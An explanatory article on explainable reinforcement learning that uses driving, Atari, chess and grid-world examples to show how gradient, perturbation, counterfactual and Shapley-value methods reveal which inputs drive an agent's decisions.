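# Explainable reinforcement learning: which inputs drive an agent's decisions, how this changes between scenarios, and how unwanted behaviour is detected

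## What is there to explain about a reinforcement learning agent?

Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is the study of why agents that learn by trial and error act as they do. It is a branch of explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to people. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, popularised the name of the wider field with a programme in 2017. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, searched mainly the next five years and found 189 studies on reinforcement learning alone. Such studies are needed largely because most capable agents store their decision rule in a neural network, and reading its many thousands of numbers does not reveal why an agent took a particular action.

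### A car and a speed limit

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. For example, an agent might control a car's acceleration and braking, a task called longitudinal control. In *LongiControl*, Dohmen, Liessner and colleagues (2021) built a simulator of this task as an illustrative real-world problem on which agents can be trained with an ordinary notebook computer. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) trained an agent to drive a single-lane route under speed limits and then examined the reasons for its choices.

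At each moment the agent observes a state. In a simplified version of the task, the state consists of four numbers, called state features: the car's speed, the current limit, the next limit, and the distance to the sign where the next limit begins. The action is an acceleration, positive or negative. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number given by a formula that the designers wrote. In this example, the reward is 1 for a second at the limit, a fraction of 1 for a second below it, and −5 for a second above it. The policy is the learned rule that turns a state into an action, or into probabilities of actions.

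Driving agents differ in their states, actions and rewards. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which the agent follows another car. Its state has five features (the gap between the cars and two velocity components for each car), its only actions are slower, idle and faster, and its rewards concern speed, keeping a safe distance and avoiding collisions.

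The agent's objective is the return, which is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even on an endless road. For example, if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.9, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

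Suppose the car is driving at a legal 70 km/h, two seconds from a 50 km/h zone. If it brakes at once, it loses a little reward for two seconds but enters the zone at the right speed, and its rewards are 0.6, 0.6, 1 and 1. If it holds its speed for one more second before braking, it enters too fast, and its rewards are 1, 0.6, −5 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return over these four seconds is 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.68 for braking at once and 1 + 0.54 − 4.05 + 0.73 = −1.78 for braking a second later.

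The value function for this toy journey contains these two figures. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state if the agent follows its policy. The value of an action in a state, Q(s, a), usually called the Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. These returns are expectations because in most environments chance affects what happens next. Some agents learn Q-values and pick the action with the highest one, while others learn the policy directly.

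With a discount factor of γ = 0.2 and the same rewards, holding speed is worth 0.93 and braking only 0.77, so the better policy by the agent's own measure is to enter the zone too fast. Braking becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.26. An onlooker who sees a car speed past the sign cannot tell whether its agent has failed to learn what the next limit means or has learned it but gives almost no weight to a penalty two seconds away, and the two problems need different repairs.

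### Why a high return proves little

Two agents can both brake in time for a lower speed limit but rely on different inputs. One responds to the value of the next limit, while the other brakes near any sign, whatever limit it shows. If every sign on the training routes lowers the limit, the agents behave alike and collect the same return, so return on those routes cannot tell them apart. On a road where the limit rises from 70 to 100, the second agent brakes unnecessarily.

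Image classifiers have the same weakness. Lapuschkin and colleagues showed in 2019 that a classifier could label an image based on a watermark, an example Bekkemoen cites.

The reward above contains nothing about passengers, so an agent is not penalised for braking hard at the last possible instant. A designer can add a term for comfort, and probably should, but Bekkemoen considers the problem general. The return may omit things that matter in real deployment because some of them, such as robustness to distribution shift (a difference between the states seen in training and those met in use), are difficult or impossible to express mathematically. Nor can anyone check every possible situation in advance. On this view, people want explanations because the return is an incomplete statement of what they want from the agent.

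A decision in a sequence is also harder to explain than a single classification. A classifier handles each image separately and gets feedback at once, so an explanation can refer to that image alone. The car's penalty of −5 in the third second results from what the agent did in the first. An explanation based only on the state in the third second would show a car passing a sign too fast, with no good action left, and would leave out the earlier decision that led to the penalty. The agent's actions also affect which states it experiences. An agent that always brakes early will hardly ever encounter the state "fast and close to a 50 sign", so there may be little reason to trust its policy there. For Bekkemoen, explaining an agent therefore means explaining the short-term and long-term consequences of its actions, its objective as the rewards define it, and how it is affected by changes in the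 starting conditions or in the way the environment responds.

### Three questions and the people who ask them

Most work in the field addresses one of three questions. The first is which state features drive a decision, in which direction and how strongly. The second is how that influence changes between scenarios, such as a falling speed limit, a rising speed limit or an open road. The third is how to recognise unwanted behaviour, meaning a pattern of actions that the designers would reject, whether or not the reward penalises it.

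A developer asks all of these questions in order to change the agent. If the next speed limit has no influence on the brake, the training routes may be one-sided, the discount factor too low or the feature badly encoded, and the developer can inspect the network and rerun the simulator to find out which. An operator, such as the manager of a fleet of these cars, has only the finished agent and needs to know when to rely on it and when to hand control to a person. The most pressing question for the operator is therefore how the influences change between scenarios. A chart of influences for each second of a drive is of little use here unless someone translates it into conditions that a person can recognise on the road.

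An auditor may have less access than the developer and has less reason to trust the developer's account. Auditors want evidence about unwanted behaviour, including kinds that nobody thought to list. For them, an explanation that merely sounds right is worse than none. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that plausible explanations with no grounding in the agent's actual decision process may increase trust without justification.

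Bekkemoen sorts these readers' questions into six finer types: how the agent works, what it did or will do, why it did something, why it did not do something else, what it would do if something happened, and how to get it to do a particular thing. "Why" and "why not" questions are about feature influence. "What if" questions are close to the scenario question, but usually concern one imagined situation rather than a whole class. Someone looking for unwanted behaviour would naturally start with "how" and "what" questions, because they have to see the behaviour before judging it. The answer to a "how to" question is a counterfactual, a changed state in which the agent would act differently.

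### Finished agents and readable ones, single decisions and whole policies

Two distinctions run through the literature. The first is between building an interpretable agent and explaining a finished one. Milani and colleagues call these intrinsic interpretability, where the model itself is understandable, such as a small decision tree, and post-hoc interpretability, where something additional is created to explain an existing model. Liessner and colleagues chose the post-hoc route so they could keep using established deep learning methods. They trained a driving agent with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, which suits continuous actions like acceleration, and then estimated how far each feature had pushed the action up or down at each time step. The estimates approximate Shapley values, which average a feature's added effect over every order in which the features could become known.

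An interpretable agent's explanation is the policy itself, so the two cannot disagree. Bekkemoen reports that such agents compete well with neural networks when the state consists of a few meaningful features, as in the car example, but that in complex environments the trees may grow too deep and the lists of rules too long for anyone to follow. Camera images are a further obstacle, since a rule about a single pixel means nothing to a reader. A common compromise is the surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex policy, but the explanation can again differ from the policy because it describes the imitation. Surrogates appeal most to people who already have a good agent and don't want to retrain it.

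Even a fully readable policy does not explain everything about an agent. Suppose the car's rule were "brake if the next limit is lower than the speed and the sign is less than 60 metres away". Anyone can see from the rule which features matter, but not what would happen at 40 metres or why training produced a threshold of 60, because a policy only has to map the present state to an action. Bekkemoen argues that inspecting an interpretable agent is not enough to reveal the consequences, so some further mechanism has to supply them.

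Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Bekkemoen, for example, uses "intrinsic" for systems that designers modify before training to produce explanations, such as by adding a component that restricts which parts of an image the network attends to. That review counts 61 studies of such systems, 18 of interpretable agents and 112 of post-hoc explanations, with a few in more than one group.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the car braked at a particular moment, and a global explanation covers the whole policy. The estimates of Liessner and colleagues are local, with one set for each time step. Averaging local explanations to get a global one can lose information. Suppose the next speed limit lowers the chosen acceleration by 2 m/s² ahead of a 50 zone and raises it by 2 m/s² ahead of a 100 zone. Over a route with equal numbers of both,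 the average influence is zero. Averaging the sizes without the signs gives 2 m/s², which shows that the feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the acceleration. Explaining how the influence of inputs changes between scenarios therefore requires statements that cover many decisions but not all of them.

### How surveys divide the field

Researchers have not agreed on a classification of XRL methods. Milani and colleagues, who sampled 49 papers from 92 candidates, divide the methods by the part of the agent they explain.

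Feature importance methods identify which features of the current state influenced an agent's action. They do not show the agent's plans or subtasks.

Methods in the category "learning process and MDP" trace behaviour to past training experience or to components of the environment, such as the reward. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal description of an environment by its states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor. These methods are most useful once someone has found an unwanted behaviour and wants to know its cause. They generally need extra information or extra learning during training, so an auditor who receives a finished agent usually cannot use them. For example, a designer who wants separate Q-values for speed and for legality has to split the reward before the agent starts to learn.

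Policy-level methods summarise long-term behaviour, so they are well suited to finding unwanted behaviour that nobody has yet noticed. Amir and Amir (2018) proposed favouring states with a large gap between the highest and lowest Q-values when choosing what to include in a summary. Two seconds before the 50 zone, that gap is 2.68 − (−1.78) = 4.46, while on an open road with no sign in sight it would be small. Milani and colleagues note that such measures pick out extreme moments, which is useful when the stakes are high, but do little to show how the agent's behaviours fit together. Some policy-level methods also group similar states, which helps in comparing scenarios.

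*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and classifies them by what they explain and how. A paper may explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action, and the methods vary within each category. For instance, a method can explain a single action by the features of the state or by the outcome the agent expects. The expected outcome explains why a car gives up reward now to avoid a penalty later.

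The two surveys classify the same work differently. Milani and colleagues put decision-tree policies under feature importance because a tree shows the features behind each action, while Saulières puts them under policy explanation because the main product is a readable policy. Saulières lists methods based on Shapley values under both action and policy, depending on whether researchers computed the values for one state or for whole episodes.

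Saulières counts 176 works that explain the policy, 90 that explain a single action and 13 that explain a sequence of actions. The suggested cause is the influence of research on classifiers, where an explanation covers either one prediction or the entire model and there is no sequence to explain. The shortage of sequence-level work mainly affects the study of unwanted behaviour, because a person who has just watched a car enter a 50 zone too fast wants to know which moment of that drive was decisive. Neither classification has a heading for how the inputs that drive decisions change between scenarios, so researchers have to piece together an answer from local attributions over many states or from policy-level methods that group states together.

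## Which inputs drove a single decision?

A driving agent opens the throttle fully, and its developer wants to know which inputs led to that. Researchers mostly answer this in one of three ways. They measure how fast the action changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount (a gradient), replace or blur a feature and record how the action changes (a perturbation), or search for the nearest state in which the agent would act differently (a counterfactual). These methods can disagree about the same decision, and a policy with two features can show why.

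### Three methods on one small policy

Suppose the throttle runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), and the agent observes two features that also run from 0 to 1. The feature x measures how far the car's speed is below the limit, and y measures how steeply the road climbs. The policy is

a = min(1, 2x + y)

When the car is far below the limit on a gentle slope, x = 1 and y = 0.2. The sum is 2.2, but the throttle cannot open further than 1, so a = 1.

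The gradient of the action with respect to a feature is the rate at which the action changes when that feature alone changes very slightly:

gᵢ = ∂a/∂sᵢ

Here sᵢ is the i-th feature of the state. While 2x + y is below 1, the gradient is 2 for x and 1 for y. At x = 1 and y = 0.2, small changes in x or y leave the throttle fully open, so both gradients are 0. The low speed alone is enough to open the throttle fully, so the zeros don't mean that neither input matters.

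When the policy is a neural network, one backward pass computes the gradients for every input, so the method takes little compute even for images, but it needs access to the network's weights. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes gradient maps that Wang and colleagues drew for a driving agent. The maps highlighted nearby cars in critical situations and nothing on a clear road. This fits the idea that the choice of action matters little on a clear road, but a map can also be blank because an input has already pushed the output to its limit.

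SmoothGrad, a method for reducing noise in gradient maps, averages the gradient over many randomly disturbed copies of the input. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used 20 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the throttle example, noise of that size would almost never bring 2x + y below 1, so the average would stay at 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about 14% of the copies would fall below the cap, and the averages would be about 0.28 for x and 0.14 for y. But many of those copies would have values outside 0 to 1, so they would not represent possible situations.

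Perturbation uses a change that is large enough to see. The score of a feature is the difference between the action in the real state and the action after someone has replaced that feature:

Sᵢ = a(s) − a(s with sᵢ replaced)

Setting x to 0 lowers the throttle from 1 to 0.2, so x scores 0.8. Setting y to 0 leaves the throttle at 1, so y scores 0. The developer only has to run the policy on altered inputs and needs no access to its internals.

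The score depends on the replacement value. If the developer replaces x with 0.5 instead of 0, the sum is 1.2, the throttle stays fully open and x scores 0 too. Zero is a reasonable replacement here because it describes a car already at the limit. But for the feature "next speed limit", zero would describe a road that doesn't exist, and the agent's reaction to it might be a poor guide to its ordinary driving. Replacing one feature at a time also misses joint effects. Setting both features to 0 lowers the throttle by 1, but the separate scores add up to only 0.8. Shapley values, covered in the next section, divide the full drop of 1 between the features.

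Written as a formula, the counterfactual is

s* = the state s′ with the smallest distance d(s, s′) for which π(s′) ≠ π(s)

If only x changes, the throttle begins to close once x drops below 0.4, a decrease of 0.6. Changing only y cannot do this, because y would have to fall below −1, which is outside its permitted range.

The definition of distance also affects the result. If d adds up the changes in the features, changing x alone gives the nearest tipping point. If d is the straight-line distance, the nearest tipping point is x = 0.5 and y = 0, at a distance of 0.54, and the explanation also includes the slope.

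Wachter and colleagues proposed one of the first ways of searching for counterfactuals, originally for classifiers. In the notation used here, their method minimises

L(s′) = λ·(π(s′) − a′)² + d(s, s′)

where a′ is the desired output and λ sets how much reaching it matters compared with staying close. Suppose the developer asks for a throttle of 0.9. The state x = 0.35 gives exactly that, at a distance of 0.65. Leaving the state unchanged costs only λ × 0.1², so unless λ exceeds about 65, the loss is lowest at the original state and the search finds no counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues used gradient descent, which has a further difficulty here. The policy is flat at x = 1, so the first term gives no direction in which to move.

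All three results for the throttle are correct, because they concern different changes to the state. The zero gradients mean a slightly noisy speed reading will not make the throttle jitter. The perturbation score of 0.8 shows that the throttle was open because the car was slow, which is useful to a developer checking whether the agent uses an input at all. The threshold of 0.4 gives an operator a margin, since the throttle will stay fully open until the car has made up 60% of its speed shortfall. To find out how sharply the throttle closes after that, the developer also needs the gradient past the threshold, which is 2.

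### Blurring parts of a game screen

When an agent sees images, its features are pixels, and the explanation is usually a saliency map, a heat map that marks the influential regions of the image. Early maps for reinforcement learning agents came mostly from gradients and were hard to read. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) suggested that this was because a gradient can describe a change to the pixels that has no physical meaning and makes the image unlike anything the game would display.

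They used a local blur instead. For each location (i, j) in the current frame I, they computed

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

where A is a blurred copy of the whole frame, ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i, j) and fades with a standard deviation of five pixels. The result is the original frame with one soft smudge. A grey square would also hide the region, but its colour and edges would add information of their own. Blurring the ball in Pong just makes its position less certain.

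The saliency of the location is then

S(i, j) = ½·‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where I′ is the smudged frame and π(I) stands for the list of scores that the network gives the actions before it turns them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues computed a second map in the same way from the network's estimate of the state's value. They blurred every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame in each direction, which makes 256 altered copies per frame.

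The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. In the saliency maps, however, the agent's own paddle was almost the only salient object as the ball approached, and the ball became salient only after the shot. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and had learned a precise sequence of moves that worked because the opponent and the ball moved predictably. They did not test the agent against a different opponent. Their agents also had a memory of earlier frames, and the blur affected only the current frame. Low saliency for the ball therefore shows that the latest frame added little information about it, but the ball's earlier positions may still have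 guided the paddle.

In a more controlled experiment, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents with a known fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the frames in three games, and the brightness of these pixels encoded the move that a strong expert agent would most probably make. They trained one group of agents to predict the expert's move with these hints, and a control group with random values in the same pixels. All the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games. This is good evidence that the method can expose reliance on a misleading input, although the researchers had placed the input there and knew where to look.

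The maps also helped diagnose weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player must avoid ghosts, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. Greydanus and colleagues then noticed that the agent received a reward of zero when a ghost caught it, so the reward did not penalize being caught.

### Does the feature matter to this action?

A blur score grows when the network's output changes for any action, including ones the agent didn't choose. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show why this is a problem. The program Stockfish, playing white, moves a bishop to trap black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every white move worse, so earlier methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting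 the value of the chosen one.

Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), needs only the Q-values of the actions before and after the perturbation. It first turns the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, with the softmax function:

P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), summed over all actions b

The specificity of a feature is Δp, the drop in the chosen action's share when the feature is removed. A change that shifts all Q-values equally leaves the shares alone, so Δp is 0. For relevance, the method computes shares among the other actions only and measures how much the perturbation rearranges them, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The two parts combine as

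K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2·K·Δp / (K + Δp)

This is a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low.

Suppose a car is behind a lorry, and its agent values braking at 2, holding speed at 1 and overtaking at 0. The agent brakes, and braking has a share of 0.67.

- Hiding the rain raises all three values by 1. The shares stay the same and SARFA gives the rain a score of 0, while a score based on the state's value would be ½ × 1² = 0.5.
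- Hiding the lorry's brake lights lowers the value of braking to 0.5. Its share falls by 0.36, the other two actions keep their proportions, and the brake lights score 0.53.
- Hiding a car in the next lane raises the value of overtaking from 0 to 3. The share of braking falls even further, by 0.42, but the other actions are rearranged (D = 0.83), and the car scores 0.48.

The correction ranks the brake lights slightly above the car in the next lane, but it can also fail. If hiding a feature raised the value of holding speed, already the second-best action, from 1 to 3, the proportions among the rejected actions would change only a little. That feature would therefore score 0.55 and rank above the brake lights.

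The best explanation also depends on the question. The car in the next lane helps explain why the agent did not overtake, but is a poor explanation of why it braked. By design, SARFA gives little weight to inputs that mainly affect actions the agent did not take, so it suits "why" questions better than "why not" questions.

Puri and colleagues tested the method with forty good club-level chess players. The players attempted fifteen puzzles, some without a map and others with a map from one of three methods. The third method, from Iyer and colleagues, used only the drop in the chosen action's Q-value.

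| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

A poor map was worse than no map. The paper describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, which these figures contradict, so the results for the weaker methods need some caution. A separate test supports SARFA more directly. Three strong players marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA's scores matched the majority view better than the other methods' scores did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92 (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), and this did not change after the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position. Most of this evidence comes from Stockfish, which is a search program with hand-made evaluation rules, not a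 reinforcement learning agent. For agents that had learned to play, the paper gives illustrative examples.

SARFA also shares some limits with other perturbation methods. It works by removing things, so it cannot show that an empty square was important. It scores each feature separately, as the simple method did with x and y. Removing a feature can also produce an impossible state, such as a game of Pong without a paddle.

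Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps for single actions, of which 10 use perturbation, 7 use gradients and 15 use attention mechanisms, which are modules inside the network that give parts of the image weights that can be displayed. Some perturbation methods hide whole objects instead of patches of pixels, which makes the maps easier to read. Huber, Limmer and André compared grey occlusion, the blur, random masks and SARFA in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021). *Attention Trajectories* moved the blur test from the network's output to an inner layer. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues questioned whether people can draw reliable conclusions from saliency maps, and a later section covers such tests.

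### How far a decision holds

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) computes exactly how much the state can change before the agent chooses a different action, which a saliency score does not show. The method applies to agents with discrete states and a deterministic policy, meaning one that always picks the same action in the same state. Its explanation consists of a robustness region and minimal counterfactuals. The robustness region is the set of states that can be reached from the original state through a series of small changes, none of which changes the action. The minimal counterfactuals are the closest states in which the agent chooses a different action.

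For a distance, they add the absolute differences of the numerical features and count 1 for every categorical feature (such as a colour) that differs:

d(s, s′) = Σ |sⱼ − s′ⱼ| over numerical features + the number of categorical features that differ

The algorithm is a breadth-first search. It starts from the original state and runs the policy on all states one step away, then on those two steps away, and so on. If the policy chooses the same action as in the original state, the algorithm adds the new state to the region and continues to its neighbours. If the action differs, the algorithm records the state as a counterfactual and does not continue from it. The first counterfactuals it finds are therefore the closest.

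In the throttle example, let x and y take only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which makes 121 states. The region around x = 1, y = 0.2 contains 91 of them. The two nearest states with a lower throttle, (x = 0.3, y = 0.2) and (x = 0.4, y = 0.1), are each seven steps away. The second also changes the slope, which the one-at-a-time perturbation had scored at 0.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried the method on Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi collects a passenger and delivers them to one of four landmarks. The state has four features (the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination), which can combine in 500 ways. They compared an agent before, halfway through and after training.

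In one state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick them up. The untrained agent drove north into a wall, and its region contained 9 states with no evident pattern. The half-trained and fully trained agents both picked up the passenger, and their regions contained 3 states that differed only in the destination. This makes sense because the destination does not affect whether a pickup is possible. Moving either the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action.

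In another state, the taxi had to travel south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent went north, away from the passenger, and its region contained only that state. The fully trained agent went south, and its region contained 125 states. So training shrank the region for a pickup, which requires precision, and enlarged it for general navigation.

Region size is therefore not a measure of quality. In their second experiment, an agent crosses a 6 × 6 MiniGrid grid to a goal. In one state, the action "move forward" had a region of 16 states, forming a corridor towards the goal. In another, the region had only 2 states, which Elashkin and Grumberg read as a sign of a brittle decision. Because a small region was a sign of competence in the pickup case, their reading depends on the judgement that moving forward should not require such precision there. That seems reasonable on an empty grid,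 but the method itself cannot establish this.

The search runs the agent's real policy rather than an imitation, so its results are exact, but only for the features and steps that the user has chosen. The number of policy runs grows with the size of the search region, so a version for large problems stops once it has found all the closest counterfactuals. If the features are raw pixels, the results may mean little to a reader.

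### Counterfactuals for agents that act over time

STACHE may examine states that the agent could not reach from its current one. This is fine for a developer probing the policy, but less so for a user who wants advice. In a chess example from Gajcin and Dusparic, a method built for classifiers was asked for a position in which a particular move would be best. It produced one that looked very similar to the original but could not be reached from it by legal moves, so a player could not use it.

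They argue that seven properties familiar from work on classifiers need new definitions for agents:

- Validity. The agent in the changed state does what the user asked about, which may be a single action, a plan or a whole policy.
- Proximity. The changed state is close in its features and also in time, meaning that few steps separate it from the original.
- Actionability. The explanation changes nothing that the user or the rules of the environment cannot change, such as the position of a fixed goal.
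- Sparsity. It changes few things, and takes into account that changing an agent's goal may cost more than changing one feature.
- Data manifold closeness. The state is realistic. For classifiers the training data define what is realistic, but an agent has no such fixed dataset. States that the agent visits are a substitute, except when the explanation involves a different goal, since the present policy may never visit the relevant states.
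- Causality. Features change together as the environment requires. A car cannot get closer to a sign without moving.
- Recourse. The user gets a sequence of available actions that leads to the changed state. In the strategy game StarCraft, for instance, the advice might be to build an army first, after which attacking becomes the best move.

Gajcin and Dusparic also point out that state features are only one kind of cause. If a self-driving taxi takes a detour, the most useful counterfactual for its passenger may be that the taxi would have gone straight to the destination had it not been on its way to collect someone else. *TalkToAgent* (2025) instead widens the range of alternative behaviours that users can ask about. They can ask what would have happened if the agent had kept to another action for a period of time, behaved in a way they describe in words, or followed a different control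 strategy.

For image-based agents, most methods use generative networks to draw new frames, but making these frames realistic is difficult. Saulières compares two such methods on a Ms. Pac-Man frame in which the agent moved right. Each method had to draw a similar frame that would make the agent move left. The method of Olson and colleagues left Ms. Pac-Man out of its frame, while a later method by Huber and colleagues kept her at least partly visible.

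RACCER, a method by Gajcin and Dusparic, runs sequences of actions in the environment from the current state to find a state where the agent's decision changes. It prefers sequences that are short, that the agent's own policy would be likely to produce, and that reliably lead to the same state despite chance. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared three variants of RACCER with a generative method on a simulated bike-sharing network, where the agent observed 38 features and moved bikes between five stations to prevent shortages. The researchers selected 100 states in which the best and worst actions differed greatly in value.

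All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the states and scored almost the same on closeness in features, but they differed in realism and speed. The generative method took more than half a day to train, then produced each explanation in under a millisecond. However, only 82% of its states satisfied the basic limits of the network, such as a station holding no more bikes than its capacity. All states from the three RACCER variants satisfied these limits because they came from the simulator. The original version, which searches a tree of possible actions, took 191 seconds per explanation and changed the fewest features. A variant that looks for future actions leading to a different decision took 35 seconds, and one that looks for a change in the agent's past took 71.

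Of these two faster variants, the search through the future suits an operator who wants to steer the system towards another decision, and the search through the past suits someone investigating a bad decision. Both need a simulator that can return to any chosen state, a feature Gajcin and colleagues had to add to theirs. For an agent running on a real street network, these searches are possible only if its developers have also built a good model of the streets.

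## What does a Shapley value say about an agent?

In the throttle example, the separate scores for x and y added up to 0.2 less than the full drop of 1. The missing 0.2 is the throttle the slope would have supplied if the speed shortfall had not been enough on its own.

Shapley values divide the whole drop among the features by revealing them one at a time and averaging over the possible orders. With both features hidden, meaning set to 0, the throttle is closed. Revealing x first opens the throttle to 1, and y adds nothing. Revealing y first opens it to 0.2, and x adds 0.8. Averaging the two orders gives x a value of (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and y a value of (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1, which sum to the whole drop of 1.

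### The formula and its four axioms

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the idea in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. To explain an agent, researchers treat the state features as the players and some number that depends on the agent, such as the probability of an action, as the proceeds. They also need a characteristic function v(C), which gives that number when the agent knows only the features in the set C. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

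φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i, and the second is what i adds to C. With three features, this share is 1/3 when C is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when C contains only one of them.

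*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote and no party can do so alone, so whichever party joins a coalition second gives it a majority. Each party is second in two of the six possible joining orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their very different sizes.

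The formula satisfies four axioms, where F is the set of all features and ∅ the empty set:

- Efficiency. The values add up to the whole difference between knowing everything and knowing nothing: Σφᵢ = v(F) − v(∅).
- Linearity. The value for a weighted sum of two games is the same weighted sum of the separate values: φᵢ(αu + βw) = α·φᵢ(u) + β·φᵢ(w). If an agent follows one policy 70% of the time and another 30%, a feature's value for the mixture is 0.7 times its value for one policy plus 0.3 times its value for the other.
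- Symmetry. Two features that always add the same amount get the same value: φᵢ = φⱼ if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C ∪ {j}) for every C without i and j.
- Nullity. A feature that never adds anything gets zero: φᵢ = 0 if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C) for every C without i.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four, and the first three are enough to derive it. The Banzhaf value, which gives every set C the same weight, does not satisfy all four. In the parliament it assigns each party 1/2, so the three values add up to 1.5 for an outcome worth 1.

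The proof shows how to divide a total once v is given, but it doesn't determine what the agent would do with a feature hidden. The policy doesn't determine this either, because its input is always a complete state. Much of the disagreement over Shapley explanations of agents is therefore about how to define v. In the throttle example, hidden features were set to 0. If they were set to x = 0.5 and y = 0 instead, the throttle would be fully open even with both features hidden, and both Shapley values would be 0.

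### SHAP

Researchers usually compute these values with SHAP, a Python package that Lundberg and Lee presented in 2017. It fills in hidden features with values from a set of recorded inputs. One way to estimate φᵢ is to put the features in a random order, keep the real values of those that come before i, and take the rest from a randomly chosen recorded state. The program then runs the policy with and without the real value of i and computes the difference. The average difference over many draws approaches the Shapley value.

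The kernel method, also from Lundberg and Lee, finds all the values at once by regression. It looks for the numbers φᵢ that minimise

Σ w(C) · [ v(C) − v(∅) − (the sum of φᵢ over the features in C) ]²

under the condition that they satisfy efficiency. The weight is w(C) = (n − 1) / [ N(C) · |C| · (n − |C|) ], where N(C) is the number of sets of the same size as C. In effect, the regression fits a model in which each known feature adds a fixed amount. For the throttle, the targets are 1 for x alone and 0.2 for y alone. They add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the regression takes 0.1 off each and again arrives at 0.9 and 0.1. With eight features, a set of one or seven features weighs 20 times as much as a set of four. The method saves time because it can work from a sample of the sets.

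Researchers have used SHAP to explain several agents, including the driving agent of Liessner and colleagues and others that control traffic signals, drones and power grids.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argued that this earlier work was incorrect or incomplete, partly because nobody had examined what the numbers mean for an agent. They called their own framework SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). Its 2025 version distinguishes three things that a Shapley value can explain, and each has its own v:

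- Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a given action in a state.
- An outcome is a consequence of that behaviour, here the expected return.
- A prediction is an estimate of the return, made by the agent or by an observer.

One example is a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives a distance of 10 miles. If the car turns right, it reaches a second junction, where the sign points left and gives 2 miles. The state has two features, direction and distance.

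Agent A uses only the direction and picks a turn at random if it cannot see the arrow. Agent B can use either feature. It turns right if it sees a right arrow or 10 miles, left if it sees a left arrow or 2 miles, and picks at random if it sees nothing. At the first junction, the probabilities of turning right are:

| Agent | Sees nothing | Direction only | Distance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
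| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For agent A, the direction adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and the distance never adds anything:

φ(direction) = ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

φ(distance) = ½·[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

For agent B, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing:

φ(direction) = φ(distance) = ½·[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

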